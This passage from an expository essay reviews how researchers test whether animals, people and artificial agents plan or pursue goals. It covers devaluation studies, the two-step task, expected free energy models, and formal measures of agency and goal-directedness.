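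Blocking a route would reveal such an agent, because its stored numbers would be out of date until it relearned them. Whether it plans is partly a question of definition. It arguably meets the standard for planning as comparison, since it represents where each option leads, including the one it rejects, although it doesn't work this out afresh each time.

Results in humans are less consistent. One well-known experiment found that extra training made people keep responding for a devalued food. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports failed attempts to replicate this. In one attempt, people trained for one day and people trained for three both favoured the food they still wanted, and in a further test under time pressure they made almost no responses for the other food. *The evaluation of devaluation* describes a preregistered replication that used money instead of food and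 also failed to reproduce the effect of training. It suggests that many apparent habits in these experiments come from weak devaluation. Someone who still quite likes crisps after eating a bowl of them has a reason to keep pressing for more, so a planner would also keep pressing.

### The two-step task

Devaluation gives one informative test per animal. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) used a task that changes the value of outcomes a little on every trial. Seventeen people each completed 201 trials. On each trial, they first chose between two symbols, A and B. Symbol A led to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue one otherwise, and B did the reverse. They then chose between two options on that screen, each with its own slowly changing chance of paying money.

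Trials with a rare transition help distinguish model-free from model-based learners. Suppose someone chooses A, lands on blue and wins. A model-free learner repeats actions that were followed by a win, so it becomes more likely to choose A again. A model-based learner takes into account that B leads to blue 70% of the time and A only 30%. If the win raises its estimate of the blue screen's value by 0.10, the value of B rises by 0.07 and that of A by 0.03, so it becomes more likely to switch to B.

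People used a mix of model-free and model-based strategies. Overall, a win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but the effect depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, as it would for a planner. Daw and colleagues fitted a model that combined the two strategies, and the median weights were 61% model-free and 39% model-based.

Akam and colleagues show that an agent using a lookup table with four entries can be mistaken for a planner in this task. Each entry specifies a first choice based on which screen appeared on the last trial and whether that trial was rewarded. For example, if the agent won on blue, it chooses B. The agent can learn these entries by trial and error without representing that B usually leads to blue, and the usual analyses will still classify it as a planner.

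People also gain little by planning in the original task. In Akam and colleagues' simulations, a model-based agent won on 55.7% of trials and a model-free one on 55.8%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also finds that planning brings no advantage in this task. Akam and colleagues simplified the task by making the common transitions more common and the screens more different in value. The model-based agent then won on 64.9% of trials and the model-free one on 59.4%, but the ordinary model-free agent also showed the supposed mark of planning. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) likewise finds that small design changes can make purely model-free agents look model-based.

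A planner can also be mistaken for someone who plans less. *Disrupted state transition learning as a computational marker of compulsivity* used choices from 1,413 people to fit a model of a planner that keeps revising its beliefs about which symbol leads where. If the planner revises them too quickly, one rare transition is enough to mislead it, and its choices resemble those of someone who plans less. So the 39% in the original study is the weight of planning in one model, not a measure of how often people planned.

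*Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes a related experiment in which Gläscher and colleagues taught people where each action led before telling them what the outcomes were worth. Past reward could not guide people's first choices, so sensible first choices had to come from a model. The advantage of model-based control declined quickly after those choices. This seems to me better evidence than the reward pattern in the two-step task, because the experimenters ruled out in advance the obvious alternative, a table of action values learned from past reward.

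### Fitting expected free energy to people's choices

A researcher can also fit a model based on expected free energy to human choices and compare it with rival models. *Active inference and the two-step task* does this with data from people doing the task designed by Daw and colleagues. The task suits this comparison because the chances of winning keep changing, so it is worth checking options that one has not tried lately.

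The natural rival is expected utility with a bonus for exploration. If *U* is an option's expected utility and *IG* its expected information gain, such a model might be

$$P(a) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,[U(a) + w\,IG(a)]\big),$$

where *w* is the weight on information and *β* controls how strongly the scores affect the choice. For a single choice, expected free energy gives

$$P(a) \propto \exp\big(\gamma\,[k\,U(a) + IG(a)]\big),$$

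where *k* is the strength of the preferences and *γ* does the work of *β*. These are the same model whenever $k = 1/w$ and $\gamma = \beta w$. For example, a *β* of 4 and a *w* of 0.5 give exactly the same choices as a *γ* of 2 and a *k* of 2. If the researcher estimates both *k* and *γ* from the data, no set of such choices can favour one model over the other.

The comparison becomes informative if the researcher fixes *γ* at 1, as the basic rule does, or measures the preferences separately. It is also informative if the rival model has a different kind of bonus, such as one for options the person has rarely tried. A better fit than a model-free learner's would show much less, because it might come only from how the models represent unknown quantities. Active-inference models usually keep a whole probability distribution for each one, while simple reinforcement learners keep a single estimate.

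### Agents and devices

Other researchers have proposed general tests for agency. Such a test must do more than check whether a system tends to return to a particular state. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) point out in *A Matter of Time* that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell all show stable or recurrent behaviour.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of a system's movements. A device maps its current input and last action directly to its next action. An agent pursues a goal, with occasional mistakes. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

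$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d},$$

where $M_g$ and $M_d$ are the average probabilities that the agent and device explanations give to the behaviour.

They tried this on a triangle moving through a grid with four coloured balloons as possible goals. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, they were hundreds of millions to 1 in favour of a device. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent, because simple reactions explained its route even less well.

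Whether a system is judged to be an agent depends on which explanations the researcher includes. A triangle that headed for one balloon and then turned towards another counted as an agent if agents could change goals, but the device explanation fitted better if they could not. Similarly, a rat that visits a cue before looking for food would seem mistaken if the researcher considered only agents that already know where the food is. Orseau and colleagues' general definition allows for uncertain agents, so a researcher could add expected-free-energy agents and test whether they predict the rat's movements better.

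That would support describing the rat as an agent, but not claiming that it compares plans. Orseau and colleagues note that AlphaGo's policy network plays the board game Go well without searching ahead. Although the network is entirely reactive, "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights.

### Adapting to changed consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks it, but the rock would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

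In the main example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. It reaches the side it chose 75% of the time and otherwise slips to the other side. Cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has a chance to find out, a mouse that wants cheese should switch sides. It should also switch if the ice changes so that it usually slips. If both things change, it should go right again. A mouse that gets all these cases right is very unlikely to be going right for any reason other than wanting cheese.

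This kind of intervention separated the keen rat from the averse one. It is better for identifying goals than for detecting planning, because the mouse may learn about the change through repeated trials, and a model-free learner would eventually adapt that way too. Devaluation experiments withhold the food to prevent such learning.

A thermostat fails the test, since it would not adapt if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. But its designers would have built it differently for a cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They say the same of a trained program whose behaviour no longer changes. The maze agent passes if an engineer can edit its table of transitions to reflect a change. If the table is fixed, the agent fails, even though it still compares plans at every step.

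Applying the test to a fish would require preferences that stay the same when the water changes, and the derivation for conservative particles does not provide such preferences.

### Degrees of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, offer a scale instead of a verdict. They measure how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random. For a single choice among *n* options, the score is

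$$\max_\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\ln \pi_\beta(a \mid s)\big] - \ln\tfrac{1}{n},$$

where *s* is what the system observes and $\pi_\beta$ is a chooser that pursues the utility function with a degree of reliability set by *β*. A mouse that sees cheese on one of two sides and goes to it 80% of the time scores 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes to it scores 0.69, the maximum.

A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because *β* can be negative. If the keen and averse rats can see the food, both score 0.11 for the goal of getting it, although one approaches it and the other avoids it. MacDermott and colleagues mention a version that gives avoidance a negative score, which would distinguish the two rats.

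The score also depends on which variables the researcher considers. Any system that behaves deterministically gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as the evidence provided by a chosen set of variables, and warn that a low score may mean the researcher overlooked the real goal. For a system that minimises expected free energy, one could compare the score for obtaining food with the score for reading a panel of useless symbols. A high score for the panel would suggest the system values information for its own sake.

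Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective, partly because goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. The paper concludes that a score reflects only how well a formal model fits a system. It is right about the level of detail. But an experimenter can often rule out some descriptions of the goal by swapping the cheese for another kind or feeding the mouse first, though there will always be finer descriptions left to test.

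### When competence requires a model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, start from what a system can achieve. They consider an agent that can pursue many different goals, each made up of a sequence of up to *n* subgoals. It must achieve each goal with at least a fraction 1 − *δ* of the best possible success rate. They prove that anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can work out how its environment behaves. If *P* is the true probability that an action leads to a certain state, the error in the estimate $\hat P$ is at most

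$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The method uses either-or goals. Suppose that pressing a sticky button opens a door 70% of the time. The researcher tells the agent that it can succeed either by turning left first and then having the door open at most *k* times in 50 presses, or by turning right first and then having it open more than *k* times. The agent's first turn shows which it is better able to achieve. As the researcher raises *k*, a good agent switches from right to left at around 35, which is 70% of 50, so the switching point gives an estimate of the door's probability of opening. With goals of 101 subgoals, the estimate is within 0.065 of the true probability for an optimal agent, and within 0.092 for an agent that succeeds only half as often as it could.

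In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the estimates improved with longer goals at about the predicted rate, even though the agents failed completely at some goals. The result does not extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover anything about the environment from the choices of an optimal agent of that kind.

Their theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment and never chooses at random. The maze agent meets neither condition, because it cannot see the food and draws its plans at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that choose at random, its result requires *δ* to be below one half and gives a less accurate estimate.

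To apply these theorems to the maze agent, a researcher would have to give it many tables of preferences and check that it does well with each. For a rat, this would mean training it to pursue many long sequences of goals. A fish that only ever feeds does not meet the theorems' conditions, even if it feeds very well.

Richens and colleagues stress that they prove that the agent's policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. An enormous lookup table that lists a good action for every combination of goal and history would also meet the theorem's conditions. One could recover the door's 70% from its entries, even though the table never compares courses of action.
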